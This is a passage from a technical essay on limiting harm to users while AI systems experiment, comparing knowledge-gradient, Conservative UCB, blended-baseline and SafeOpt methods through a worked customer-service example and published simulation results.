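This is a strong defence. If the company's prior is right, customers as a group can expect to do at least as well as if the company had never experimented. The policy lowers one customer's expected score by a point only when the expected gain to later customers is larger. A customer who did not know her place in the queue would have good reason to want the company to use this policy. Where the same people use a system hundreds of times, as programmers do with code completion, many who lose on an early trial benefit later.

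But the theorem concerns the expected total at the end. In the running example, the company is an expected point behind after the first customer, which already breaks a cap of 0.5 points per customer that must hold at every moment. The theorem also allows any distribution of losses among individuals, and it lets gains to others offset any loss, including irreversible harm.

The theorem also compares the policy with whatever looks best under the prior, not with the baseline. Suppose the company had been too optimistic and put the new procedure's average at 10.5. "Ceasing to learn" would then mean giving the untested procedure to all 100,000 customers. If its true average were 7, a policy that did at least as well as that could still do worse than the baseline. The policy would probably discover the error soon enough, since it keeps updating its estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that,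 because it takes its expectations under the same mistaken prior.

We can learn little about this danger from the published tests, because Edwards and colleagues drew each option's true average in their simulations from the same prior that the policies used. Every policy therefore started with correct beliefs about how good options tend to be. A company testing a new procedure may not have that advantage, since its prior may come from the team that designed the procedure.

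### How soon the policy gives up

In the running example, the knowledge-gradient policy loses very little in total even without a cap, because it abandons the new procedure too easily.

With about 100,000 customers to come, the policy continues with the new procedure as long as its estimate is less than about 3.6 × σ̃ below 10. As results come in, σ̃ shrinks, so the estimate has to be closer to 10 for the policy to continue. This amounts to keeping a running total of how far each customer on the new procedure falls short of 10, subtracting any excess over 10, and dropping the procedure when the total passes about 29 points. The prior counts as 16 customers who each fell 1 point short, so a net shortfall of about 13 points from real customers is enough to end the trial. By comparison, a single customer's score typically varies by 8 points.

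If the new procedure is worse than the baseline, customers lose about 18 points in total, on average, before the policy drops it (the last score usually pushes the total well past 13). This loss is nearly the same whether the procedure's true average is 9 or 7, because the policy drops a worse procedure sooner. With a true average of 7, a fixed test on 1,000 customers would lose 3,000 points.

The policy can fall short when the new procedure is better, because an unlucky run of scores can make the policy drop it. A standard approximation for random walks puts the chance of this at about one in three if the procedure's true average is 12, and almost 60% if it is 11. The policy never returns to the procedure, because using the baseline gives no new information about it and the number of customers who could benefit keeps falling. Averaged over the prior, the policy's expected gain over the baseline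 is about 25,000 points, compared with about 37,600 for the fixed test.

So the policy accepts a loss on one customer that a cap might forbid, and then often fails to produce the benefit meant to justify it. That would be fine if the only aim were to keep the total loss small, but a policy that stops exploring so readily doesn't balance the interests of present and future users well.

### When one trial looks worthless

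The policy stops exploring too soon because it values each trial as if it were the last. A single score, with a standard deviation of 8, rarely changes the company's decision, but a few scores together might. In the running example, two trials together are worth about 0.0195 points per later customer, more than five times the 0.0035 that one trial is worth. The value per trial is highest for a batch of six, at about 0.0157, and declines for larger batches.

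In the extreme case, the first row of the table above, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the knowledge gradient is so small that the policy would try the new procedure only if 180 quadrillion customers were still to come. Yet knowing the procedure's true average would be worth about 8,300 points over 100,000 customers.

This pattern also limits what anyone can prove about the policy. For learning before release, where only the final choice counts, Wang and Powell show that the knowledge gradient achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected result if each further trial is worth no more than the one before. They also show that, for any independent normal prior and noisy outcomes, this condition fails in some situations.

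Yes-or-no outcomes can make a trial look worthless to a knowledge-gradient policy. Russo and Van Roy consider a known option that succeeds half the time and an unknown one that succeeds either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. Suppose the unknown option has a 20% chance of being the better kind. After one success, its estimated success rate is still only 46%, so the first result cannot change the decision and the knowledge gradient is zero. Two successes would raise the estimate to about 60%, but the policy never tries the option, however many users are still to come. Over 100,000 trials, never trying it loses an expected 5,000 successes.

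A common repair, called KG\*, calculates the value of a batch of trials of the same option and picks the batch size with the highest value per trial. In the running example, that is a batch of six, which is worth its expected loss of 6 points if at least about 64 customers remain after it. The repair makes the policy more useful but also leads it to explore sooner, so a company that adopts it has more need of a cap.

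Russo and Van Roy propose a different rule, *information-directed sampling*. It chooses among options at random, with probabilities that minimise

(expected regret on this trial)² / (expected information about which option is best)

The rule gives weight to information even if that information cannot change the next decision on its own. In the example with the 20% chance, it always gives the unknown option some probability, so it eventually learns what that option is worth. Russo and Van Roy also prove that its expected regret grows at most with the square root of the number of trials.

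In simulated problems with ten options, yes-or-no outcomes and 1,000 trials, the average regret was 51.0 for the knowledge gradient, 18.4 for KG\* and 18.0 for information-directed sampling. The knowledge gradient had a slightly lower median regret than information-directed sampling, 11.9 against 13.3, but its average was much higher because it sometimes got stuck on a poor option. In the worst tenth of runs, its regret was above 159, compared with about 36 for information-directed sampling.

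The rules also impose losses differently. For the first customer in the running example, expected regret is about 0.4 points with the baseline and 1.4 with the new procedure, and only the new procedure provides information. The ratio is then smallest when the customer has about a 40% chance of getting the new procedure. At that chance, the expected loss before the draw is about 0.4 points, which happens to be within a 0.5-point cap applied at that stage.

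This 40% does not depend on how many customers remain, so the rule places no greater burden on the next customer when a million are still to come than when a thousand are. But it would also experiment on the last customer, when nobody is left to benefit. The knowledge gradient avoids this by taking into account the number of customers still to come, but neither rule limits harm.

### Choosing an option that is worse and teaches less

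The usual justification for exploration is that the user's loss produces useful knowledge. Edwards and colleagues found that this justification can fail for the knowledge gradient, which sometimes chooses a *dominated* option, meaning one that has a lower expected result than another option and less left to learn about it.

Suppose a customer-service AI has two procedures for handling a difficult kind of complaint, and each attempt either resolves the complaint or does not. The company's knowledge of procedure A is equivalent to 1 success in 10 attempts, and its knowledge of procedure B to 1 success in 11. A has the higher estimated success rate, 10% against 9.1%, and the company has more left to learn about A because it has less evidence, so A is better on both counts.

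One more result for A cannot put it behind B. If A succeeds, it stays ahead, and if it fails, its record becomes 1 in 11, equal to B's. A's knowledge gradient is therefore zero. If B succeeds, its record becomes 2 in 12, or 16.7%, and it overtakes A. B's knowledge gradient is about 0.006 per later user, while choosing B lowers the current user's chance of success by about 0.009, so the policy chooses B whenever at least two later users remain.

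This cannot happen with normally distributed outcomes, because a result can then move an estimate equally far in either direction, without limit. The running example is therefore safe, but many deployed systems are not, because they record yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user accepted a suggestion or whether a problem was solved. The error is most common when success is rare. In simulations where each later result counted for 2% less than the one before, Edwards and colleagues lowered the average success rate under the prior from one in two to one in eleven. The knowledge gradient's performance fell below that of a policy that never explores on purpose.

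The policy can also abandon an option immediately after that option produces the best possible result. An optimal policy never does this, because an option that was worth choosing before a success is still worth choosing afterwards.

Both problems come from looking only one result ahead, and the first is easily fixed by forbidding the policy to choose a dominated option. That version did much better in the simulations with rare successes, and a version that also corrects how the formula undervalues the leading option did better still. A company that uses the knowledge gradient on yes-or-no outcomes has no good reason to leave out the first correction, since it spares users a loss that brings no benefit.

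### When each trial is a patient

Supporters of the knowledge gradient recommend it above all for settings where trials are few and expensive. In Wang and Powell (2016), *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes*, each trial is a patient who needs a knee replacement, and the system chooses the physician. Each trial raises ethical concerns, and few patients are alike. Wang and Powell argue that rules designed for web advertising explore more than necessary, to the detriment of the patients being treated, whereas the knowledge gradient can use what doctors already know and learn quickly from each case.

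The policy also accepts less loss when there are fewer later users to benefit. The data covered 212 episodes of treatment. If the customer-service company had only 212 customers, the knowledge gradient would not give any of them the new procedure, since it takes 287 later customers to justify the expected loss. In Wang and Powell's version of the rule, however, the operator sets the number of later users as a planning horizon. Knee replacements will go on indefinitely, so a hospital could justify a very large number, and each patient's outcome would then carry correspondingly less weight in the choice of treatment.

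Nobody knows how a patient would have fared with a different physician, so Wang and Powell took the patients' characteristics from the records and simulated the outcomes. They reduced almost 2,000 recorded diagnoses and procedures to 31 features, let the system choose among 20 physicians, and repeated the simulation 500 times. They counted an episode as a success if its costs after the operation stayed below \$4,937, as they did in two-thirds of the real episodes. The best version of the knowledge gradient raised the success rate by around 25% compared with assigning physicians at random, which is roughly what happens when patients get the first available physician.

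The knowledge gradient's good performance in this simulation is weaker support for experimenting on patients than it sounds. Always choosing the physician who currently looked best also did well, perhaps because the variety of patients led the system to try different physicians anyway. The best version of the knowledge gradient explored less, because Wang and Powell had halved the standard deviations used to calculate the value of information. They made this change to deal with the low apparent value of single yes-or-no results, although the obvious remedy for that problem is to explore more. Most of the benefit in this simulation seems to have come from using past results, with deliberate exploration adding little.

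The measure of success is a bigger problem because it is based on cost. A patient who skips rehabilitation and limps for years may count as a success if the treatment cost less than \$4,937.

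## Limiting the total loss with a reliable baseline

A company that wants to use a knowledge-gradient policy while limiting what its customers lose can check the policy's proposals before acting on them. Whenever the policy proposes something other than the baseline, the check calculates whether a bad result would break the limit. If it would, the customer gets the baseline. Wu and colleagues designed such a check for the cumulative cap, under which the system must always have earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then.

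### Nine customers pay for one

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a popular exploring rule. The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, resembles interval estimation. It calculates an interval for each option that very probably contains its true average, and chooses the option whose interval has the highest upper end. On trial t, Conservative UCB works as follows:

1. It sets both ends of the baseline's interval to b, the average that the company already knows.
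2. For every other option, it takes the average result so far and adds and subtracts a margin. It replaces a negative lower end with zero, because the method assumes that no option's true average is below zero. An untried option has a lower end of zero and no upper limit.
3. It proposes the option with the highest upper end.
4. It calculates a lower bound on the loss budget that would remain after using the proposed option. This is the sum of the lower ends of all options used so far, plus the lower end of the proposed option, minus (1 − α) × b × t.
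5. If the result is zero or more, the customer gets the proposed option. Otherwise, the customer gets the baseline.

Suppose α is 10%. With a baseline average of 10 points, this allows an average loss of 1 point per customer, twice the cap used so far. UCB's choice for the first customer is the new procedure, because it is untried. The new procedure might be worth 0 points, so the bound is 0 − 9 = −9, and the customer gets the baseline instead. Each baseline customer then adds 10 points to the total, while the requirement rises by only 9. After nine baseline customers, the bound for the tenth trial is 9 × 10 + 0 − 9 × 10 = 0, and the new procedure gets its first customer.

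How soon the next trial comes depends on the margin. In the simplest version, it is

σ × √(2 ln(K × n³ / δ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of single outcomes, K is the number of options besides the baseline, n is the number of trials of this option and δ is the accepted probability of error. The n³ makes the intervals hold at all times at once. An ordinary 97.5% interval would not be enough, because a company that recalculates it after every customer has thousands of chances to be wrong.

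With σ at 8 and δ at 2.5%, the margin after one trial is about 22 points, so almost any first score leaves the lower end at zero, and the company must serve nine more customers with the baseline before the next trial. The lower end rises above zero after about 20 trials, or 200 customers, if the new procedure's scores average 9, and after about ten trials if they average 12. Step 4 counts every past trial at the current lower end, so better evidence also raises the value of past trials. After about 260 customers, this revaluation adds to the budget faster than new trials can use it up, and the company never needs the baseline again.

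### What the cap costs

The table shows how the number of points lost because of the cap depends on α if the new procedure's scores steadily average 12. Without the cap, UCB would give every customer the new procedure, so each customer who gets the baseline instead loses an average of 2 points.

| α | Baseline customers before the first trial | Baseline customers in total | Points given up |
|---|---|---|---|
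| 10% | 9 | about 180 | about 360 |
| 5% | 19 | about 460 | about 910 |
| 1% | 99 | about 2,900 | about 5,800 |

Even the strictest of these caps is cheap compared with the 200,000 points that the company would give up by never leaving the baseline.

The general result covers options with averages between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1 or less. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB respects the cap at every moment and its regret after n trials is at most of the order of

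√(n × K × L) + K × L / (α × b)

where L grows only with the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual cost of learning, which UCB pays without any cap. The second is the price of the cap.

The extra loss from the cap is an added term because the system needs the baseline only to cover the shortfall its experiments might have caused. That possible shortfall almost stops growing once the system has ruled out the bad options. Each baseline trial covers α × b of it, so a smaller α means more baseline trials. The loss from each trial depends on how far the baseline falls short of the best option. If the baseline is nearly the best, the cap adds almost no loss, however strict it is.

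No other algorithm can do much better. Wu and colleagues show that any algorithm that stays within the cap has, in some situation, a regret of at least √(K × n) / 7.2 or K / (51.5 × α × b), whichever is larger. These two quantities match the two terms above except for constants and logarithms.

The reason is that detecting a small difference can require a large total loss. To tell whether an option is better or worse than the baseline by a small amount d, a system needs on the order of 1/d² trials. If the option is worse, each trial loses d, so the test loses about 1/d in total, which grows as d shrinks. The cap limits the total loss to α × b × n. With K options to test, the system therefore cannot detect differences much smaller than K / (α × b × n) without exceeding the cap. If it misses an improvement of that size, it forgoes about K / (α × b) over n trials.

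A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until the budget covers the worst regret that UCB could incur over the whole period, and then runs UCB without a check. The cap then multiplies the regret from learning by about 1 / (α × b) instead of adding to it. With α at 10%, it takes 9,000 baseline customers to build up enough budget for 1,000 trials of an option that might average zero. Conservative UCB needs about 180 if the new procedure is good, because it revises its estimate of the danger after every result.

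In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the baseline averaged 0.5, one option averaged 0.6 and three others averaged 0.4. With α at 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well per trial as UCB without a cap. A method that had to meet the cap only at the end did considerably better than Conservative UCB because it could explore early. This weaker requirement has no advantage in the worst-case theory, but in practice requiring the cap to hold at every moment can noticeably reduce performance.

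Much of this added regret comes from crude estimates of the budget. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost as low as that of UCB without a cap. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each option it has tried. To estimate the budget better, their algorithm adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single margin for luck in the total. Good and bad luck on different options partly cancel out, so with ten options tried equally often, the single margin is about a third as large as the ten separate margins combined.

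Their algorithm also adds a step when UCB's proposal fails the check. Before using the baseline, it looks for another option that passes and might be better. Garcelon and colleagues tested both changes on 70 problems with ten yes-or-no options each and α at 5%. Even in the problem where the changes helped least, they cut regret by more than half.

### Any rule can make the proposals

The cap holds if every interval contains its option's true average at all times, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The budget starts at zero. If a proposed option passes the check, the true budget after the trial is at least the calculated bound, which is not negative. If the option fails, the customer gets the baseline, which adds α × b to a budget that was not negative before. The budget therefore never falls below zero.

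This argument holds however the system chose its proposal. Cheng makes the same point about a related method, whose guarantee covers any set of candidate options, even if they were generated in response to earlier results. A knowledge-gradient policy can therefore replace UCB in step 3 without weakening the cap.

In the running example, the combination works well if the new procedure is bad. If its true average is 9, the knowledge-gradient policy stops trying it after about 18 trials on average. The check spreads those trials over about 180 customers but hardly changes the policy's decisions, since almost 100,000 customers are still to come. Only the policy uses the company's prior, so an optimistic prior affects what the system tries but not whether the cap holds. The company could use the prior in the check too. The prior's 97.5% lower limit of 5.1 points would allow the first trial on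 the fifth customer instead of the tenth, but the cap would then depend on the prior being right.

The regret theorem does not carry over to the knowledge gradient, because the proof relies on two properties of UCB that the knowledge gradient lacks. First, UCB proposes an inferior option only while the upper end of that option's interval is at least as high as the best option's true average, which can happen at most about 4L/d² times if the option is worse than the best by d. Second, UCB cannot permanently stop proposing the best option, because the upper end of that option's interval stays above its true average.

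Edwards and colleagues show that the knowledge gradient of a promising option can be zero whenever outcomes have a maximum, as in the yes-or-no case described earlier. Suppose the company's outcome scale ended at 25 points. The prior counts as much as 16 customers averaging 9, so a first score of 25 would raise the estimate only to (16 × 9 + 25) / 17, or about 9.9. The policy would therefore never propose the new procedure, however many customers were still to come. Even if the procedure's true average were 12, the policy would stay within the cap but never collect the data to show it.

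A company that wants both guarantees needs a proposing rule with a useful regret bound of its own. For a cap on realised rewards, Du and colleagues give a check that works with any bandit algorithm as the proposing rule. They prove that the combined regret is at most the algorithm's own regret bound plus a constant that does not grow with the number of trials.

The cap still depends on the intervals. If single outcomes vary more than the company assumed, the margins are too narrow. If the new procedure gets worse over time, the check still counts old results that no longer apply. In either case the system can exceed the cap while its calculation shows budget remaining. Even if every assumption holds, the intervals can be wrong with probability up to δ, and then the guarantee doesn't limit the loss. Wu and colleagues show that running the algorithm with a stricter α can make the cap hold on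 average, with these failures included. With δ at 2.5%, an α of about 7.7% would guarantee an average loss of no more than 10%.

### When the baseline is uncertain or the results are noisy

Conservative UCB can also run when the company does not know the baseline's average. It then calculates an interval for that average as well, and uses the upper end to work out how much more reward the system needs to stay within the limit. The regret guarantee has the same form, with one constant rising from 6 to 7, and not knowing the average made only a small difference in Wu and colleagues' simulations.

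Old records of the baseline help less than one might expect. Cheng simulated a system whose earlier data all came from the baseline, as is true of most companies with an established procedure. Even with the improved comparison described earlier, the system fell back on the baseline in 92% of rounds, because it had counted each early trial at a pessimistic value and never revised that value. When Cheng let it revalue all its past trials using current evidence, as Conservative UCB does, the share fell to 12%. A standard algorithm without a check broke the 5% cap in 16% of runs, while none of the versions with a check did. The simulations did not include drifting averages or wrong assumptions about noise.

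Du and colleagues use the total reward the system has actually received instead of intervals. They allow a trial of a new option only if that total would still meet the requirement should the trial yield zero. With α at 10% and a baseline that always yields 10, the first trial again comes in round ten. If that trial yields 7, the system has to use the baseline for only two rounds before the next trial, because the check counts the 7 points immediately. Conservative UCB would require nine rounds. In experiments with yes-or-no rewards and up to 144 options, their method had much lower regret than Conservative UCB.

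This check also works if the options' averages change over time. Wu and colleagues use almost the same check when the other options' rewards can follow any pattern, even one designed to mislead the system. The cap still holds with certainty, but the term it adds to their regret bound now grows with 1 / (α × b)², so halving α quadruples that term. The method needs rewards that are never negative and a baseline whose reward never changes. The customer-service company meets neither condition because its individual scores vary widely and can fall below zero.

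Some systems learn from comparisons instead of scores, for example by showing a user two answers and recording which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adapts the check to this kind of feedback. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the new algorithms never broke the cap, while the unconstrained ones broke it in almost every setting. The constraint reduced performance most when α was small. However, the cap counts only the better of the two options shown, so a user who sees one good answer and one terrible answer counts as well served.

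### Checking only now and then

Garcelon and colleagues describe a version of the cap that has to hold only at regular checkpoints, such as when a manager looks at the results once a week. The system may explore as long as it could still be within the cap at the next checkpoint by using the baseline for everyone until then.

Suppose the company checks after every 1,000 customers, with α at 10%. It can give the new procedure to its first 100 customers, even if the procedure might average zero. At worst, those trials would use up 900 points of budget, and giving the other 900 customers the baseline would add those points back. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears. In a test with real ratings of jokes, regret approached that of an algorithm without a cap as the checkpoints became less frequent.

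The drawback is that the only limit on the loss between checkpoints is the need to recover it by the next checkpoint. The system must also know when the checkpoints will come. Garcelon and colleagues point out that if someone can inspect the results at any moment, the only safe course is to respect the cap on every trial. This version is therefore better suited to a limit meant to protect the company's finances than to one meant to protect its customers.

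### Different customers and lasting effects

The discussion so far has assumed that all customers are alike, but the best procedure for a billing question may be a poor one for a technical fault. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of user and option by a list of features and assumes that the expected result is a weighted sum of them, with weights that the system learns. For its check, the system uses the least favourable weights that fit the data and calculates whether the total would still meet the requirement. A trial on one kind of customer can therefore also show what is safe for another kind.

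Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the extra loss from keeping to the cap does not grow with the number of rounds. In their simulations, with 100 options and the tenth best as the baseline, the algorithm never broke the cap, while the version without a check often did so in the first 1,000 rounds. The guarantee can fail, though, if the weighted sum describes customers' responses poorly, because the true situation may then not be among those the check considers.

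All these methods assume that using the baseline is always safe and always rebuilds the budget, which can be wrong if actions have lasting effects. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study systems whose actions change the situation they face next. For example, a shop that tries an unusual ordering policy may end up with a full warehouse. When it returns to its old policy, it earns less than if it had never switched. Similarly, a customer-service AI that has promised a refund cannot undo that promise by returning to the baseline.

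The check must therefore estimate how much the system would earn from its current situation, and subtract an allowance for the loss from getting back to normal. It also has to approve a policy for a stretch of time, because switching policies after every step would make the results impossible to predict. Garcelon and colleagues prove that an algorithm with such a check respects the cap with high probability. However, the number of steps on which it has to use the baseline can grow with the square root of time, much faster than in the bandit problem. In a simulated inventory problem, the algorithm never exceeded the cap, while the same algorithm without the check often did, especially when α was small.

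The proof assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows, which rules out irreversible harm. The problem is much easier if the task consists of separate episodes that start from the same point. If conversations with the system do not affect each other, the company can treat each one as a trial and use the simpler check.

Sometimes a system has no baseline to return to. *SHPRR* (2026) considers a learner that must keep its total shortfall against an established option within a fixed budget but cannot use that option, so only good results from the options it is testing can restore the budget. Cheng notes that without a safe option, a system has to stop when nothing passes the check. Stopping may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a customer-service AI has to keep answering customers.

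### Who bears the loss

The cumulative cap limits the company's total loss but does little to limit the loss to any one customer. With α at 10%, the tenth customer may get a procedure with an expected loss of 10 points, ten times the average loss the cap allows.

The cap becomes even looser when a new option does well. Suppose the new procedure averages 12 points and the company gives it to 10,000 customers. Each of them adds 3 points to the budget, since the requirement rises by only 9. With those 30,000 points, the company could give more than 3,300 customers in a row an option that averages zero. UCB would drop such an option after about a dozen trials, so the damage would be small in practice, but this protection comes from the rule that proposes options, not from the cap. A company that replaces UCB with another rule keeps the guarantee on the total and may lose this protection without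 noticing.

A percentage cap also allows more total loss the longer the system runs. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so a long-running system doesn't build up a large allowance. Because the limit applies to the total, a few people can still bear most of the loss.

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives every episode its own exploration budget. In medicine, an episode is the treatment of one patient, so good results for one patient cannot be used to justify experiments on another. The algorithm follows an exploring policy and overrides it when the current patient's budget might run out. On treatment tasks for sepsis and HIV, it learned while keeping every patient's results good relative to the baseline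 policy.

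## Limiting the loss on every trial

Under a cumulative cap, the company can serve nine customers with the baseline and then take a risk with the tenth. A per-trial cap protects the tenth customer too, because the company can't use good results for the other nine to justify that risk.

When the cap applies to every trial, the system cannot test an unknown option directly, because a single trial might break the cap. Suppose the company caps the loss at 0.5 points for every customer and wants to be 97.5% sure of staying within that cap. The new procedure might average as little as 5.1 points against the baseline's 10, so the company cannot try it on anyone, no matter how many customers are still to come.

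The company can get around this only by learning about the new procedure from something similar but less risky. To do that, it needs a safe starting point and some reason to believe that small changes have small effects. Suppose the two procedures differ only in how confident the AI must be in an answer before it replies without involving a human. The baseline requires 80% confidence and the new procedure 70%. The company could then start by trying 79%.

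### Blending a little exploration into the baseline

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, study actions that consist of several numbers, such as the amounts of different drugs in a treatment. The expected result is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the system has to learn the weights. While it knows little, it takes the baseline action and mixes in a small random change:

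action = (1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random action

Let r be the baseline's expected result, and suppose that the random action's expected result cannot be worse than −S. The blend's expected result is then at least (1 − ρ) × r − ρ × S. The cap requires at least (1 − α) × r, which gives the permitted share of exploration:

ρ ≤ α × r / (S + r)

When the baseline's result varies from trial to trial, Moradipari and colleagues use its lowest value in the numerator and its highest in the denominator, which is safe in every case. In their simulation, α was 20%, the baseline's expected result was 0.5 and S was 1, so the permitted share was 0.1 / 1.5, or about 6.7%. The expected result in the early rounds was close to 0.475, above the floor of 0.4.

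If customers' scores change linearly with the AI's confidence setting, a setting of 79% is equivalent to a blend of one part new procedure and nine parts baseline. If the new procedure averages only 5 points, the blend still averages 9.5, which is just within the cap. The company could also reach a 10% share by giving the whole new procedure to one customer in ten, but that customer would bear the full risk. The blend changes every customer's service slightly, and no customer's expected loss exceeds 0.5 points.

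The drawback is that a tenth of the change has a tenth of the effect, while individual scores vary as much as before. A test at 79% therefore needs 6,400 customers to provide as much information about the new procedure as a direct test on 64. If the new procedure averages 9, the per-trial cap reduces the loss per customer but raises the total loss tenfold, from 64 points in the direct test to 640 in the blended one.

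The system can move beyond small blends. After each trial, it works out which weights are still plausible and lists the actions that would be above the floor under all of them. Once it has enough varied data, it draws one plausible set of weights at random and takes the listed action that is best under those weights. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of trials spent on the blended baseline grows only with the logarithm of the total number of trials, whereas the bound for an earlier algorithm grew with the square root. But the newer bound contains 1/α⁴, so halving the permitted loss can multiply it by sixteen. Not knowing the baseline's exact result increases the bound by much less, at most a factor of four in the largest term.

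Li and colleagues use a similar blend for tasks with several steps. At each step, their system follows an exploring policy with some probability and the baseline otherwise. It keeps that probability low enough that even a pessimistic estimate of the episode's total reward stays above the threshold. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the cap adds a fixed amount to the regret, and halving the permitted loss quadruples that amount. If nobody can supply a baseline, the system can extract one from old records, provided there are enough of them.

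The blending in the first of these methods is safe only if the straight-line assumption holds. If the AI did no harm at 79% or 78% but started to give dangerous answers at 72%, good results near the baseline would lead the system to adopt the new procedure in full.

### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, can handle results that follow a curve rather than a straight line, but it needs a limit on how fast they can change and a bound on the curve's overall size and roughness. Engineers have used it to tune robots, and medical researchers have used it to adjust electrical stimulation of the brain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm in detail and tests its guarantee.

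Let L be the steepest slope that the results could have, and h the lowest acceptable average. If a setting very probably averages at least ℓ, then every setting within a distance of

(ℓ − h) / L

is safe too. With a margin of 2 points and a slope of at most 0.5 points per unit, the system can move 4 units.

In the running example, a unit is one percentage point of required confidence, and the floor is 9.5. The baseline's margin is only 0.5 points, so at first the company can go no lower than 79%. Suppose that the average in fact rises by 0.5 points for each percentage point down to 76%, where it reaches 12, and then stays level. After about 1,000 customers at one setting, the 97.5% lower limit is about 0.5 points below the average, and the safe set grows as follows:

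| Setting tested | True average | Lower limit | Margin above 9.5 | Safe down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (baseline) | 10 | 10 (already known) | 0.5 | 79% |
| 79% | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 78% | 11 | 10.5 | 1 | 76% |
| 76% | 12 | 11.5 | 2 | 72% |
| 72% | 12 | 11.5 | 2 | 68% |

After about 4,000 customers, the company may use the new procedure. A real system would need more customers, because it recalculates the limits after every trial and has to allow for the chance of error each time.

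SafeOpt does not work through the settings in a fixed order. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a model with correlated beliefs about a whole curve, to calculate an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. It then takes an interval of β standard deviations on either side of each estimate. On every trial it goes through these steps:

1. It finds the safe set from the lower ends of the intervals and the slope limit.
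2. It lists the safe settings that might be the best, meaning those whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end.
3. It lists the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set, meaning those where a result at the upper end would make some new setting safe.
4. It tries the setting with the widest interval on either list.

If the intervals are right, SafeOpt keeps every trial within the limit with the chosen probability. Under further conditions, it also finds the best setting it can reach safely, though this may not be the best setting overall. Suppose the average dips to 9.4 at 78% before climbing to 12 at 70%. The company cannot cross the dip without breaking the limit, so it never discovers the better settings beyond it. It would need outside evidence that a setting beyond the dip is safe, and could then use that setting as a second starting point.

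### A knowledge gradient that respects the safe set

Fiedler and colleagues note that a system stays safe however it chooses among the settings in a valid safe set. A company can therefore keep its knowledge-gradient policy and remove the settings it has not shown to be safe.

Correlated beliefs are useful here because they let the system learn about a risky setting from a safe one. If the effect is again a straight line, a customer at 79% who scores 10 points more than expected raises the estimate for the new procedure by about 0.06 points. The same 10-point difference under the new procedure would raise it by about 0.6 points.

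The value of this information depends on what the system will be allowed to do with it. If the calculation counts only the settings that are safe today, the knowledge gradient is practically zero. The system expects the 79% setting to average 9.9 points, slightly less than the baseline, and a single score barely changes that estimate. Every customer therefore gets the baseline, and the safe set never grows, even if the new procedure would average 12 points.

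Counting all settings, safe or not, causes the opposite problem. Trying 79% on 600 customers provides as much information about the new procedure as six direct trials, the batch with the highest value per trial in the earlier calculation. The estimate for the new procedure would then have about a 17% chance of being above 10, which counts as a benefit in the calculation. But the company would still be so uncertain that it would need an estimate of at least about 12.8 to be 97.5% sure of respecting the cap. The chance of that is around one in 10,000, so the 600 customers would almost certainly have lost out for information the company could not yet use.

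A full calculation would include each trial's effect on the future safe set and would cover many trials ahead. That is much harder than using the knowledge gradient, which is attractive because its formula fits in a spreadsheet. A company could more simply reserve some trials for SafeOpt's list of settings that might enlarge the safe set, while using the knowledge gradient to choose the rest. Without a step like this, the system is liable to stay within the current safe set, because testing its edge has no immediate benefit.

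### How often SafeOpt breaks its limit

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the number of standard deviations, β. The correct value has two parts:

β = B + an allowance for noise

The allowance depends on the data and the chosen confidence level. B is an upper bound on the curve's *norm*, a measure of its size and roughness relative to curves that are likely under the model. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of used a fixed β, usually 2, 3 or 4, instead of calculating it, so the proof no longer applies.

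To see whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random curves with a norm of 10 and 10,000 sets of noisy data for each. With β at 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole curve in about 27% of cases, though the rate varied greatly from curve to curve. The test was demanding because the data covered only a quarter of the range over which the intervals had to hold.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 curves, with 20 trials per run. The table shows how many runs included at least one unsafe trial and how many never started exploring. The last column gives the quality of the final setting, on a scale from the safety limit (0%) to the best possible result (100%).

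| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never started | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound correct (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The versions with a norm bound were set to a failure probability of 1%. When the bound was too low, the average failure rate over all curves was still within 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each curve separately, and a rate of 13% clearly violates it. A company has only one curve and cannot tell whether it is one of those with a high failure rate.

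Raising the bound as a precaution can prevent the system from exploring at all. With a bound twice as high as necessary, more than two-thirds of the runs never started, because the intervals were too wide for the system to show that any new setting was safe. The company also cannot find a good β by trial and error, since each error would make a real customer lose more than the cap allows. It would have to know the bound in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues found no method for deriving one from the kind of knowledge practitioners have.

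### Safety from a slope limit alone

Their own solution, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety calculation. It needs only the slope limit L and a limit E on how far a single result can be from the true average. After a result y at one setting, another setting at distance d is safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

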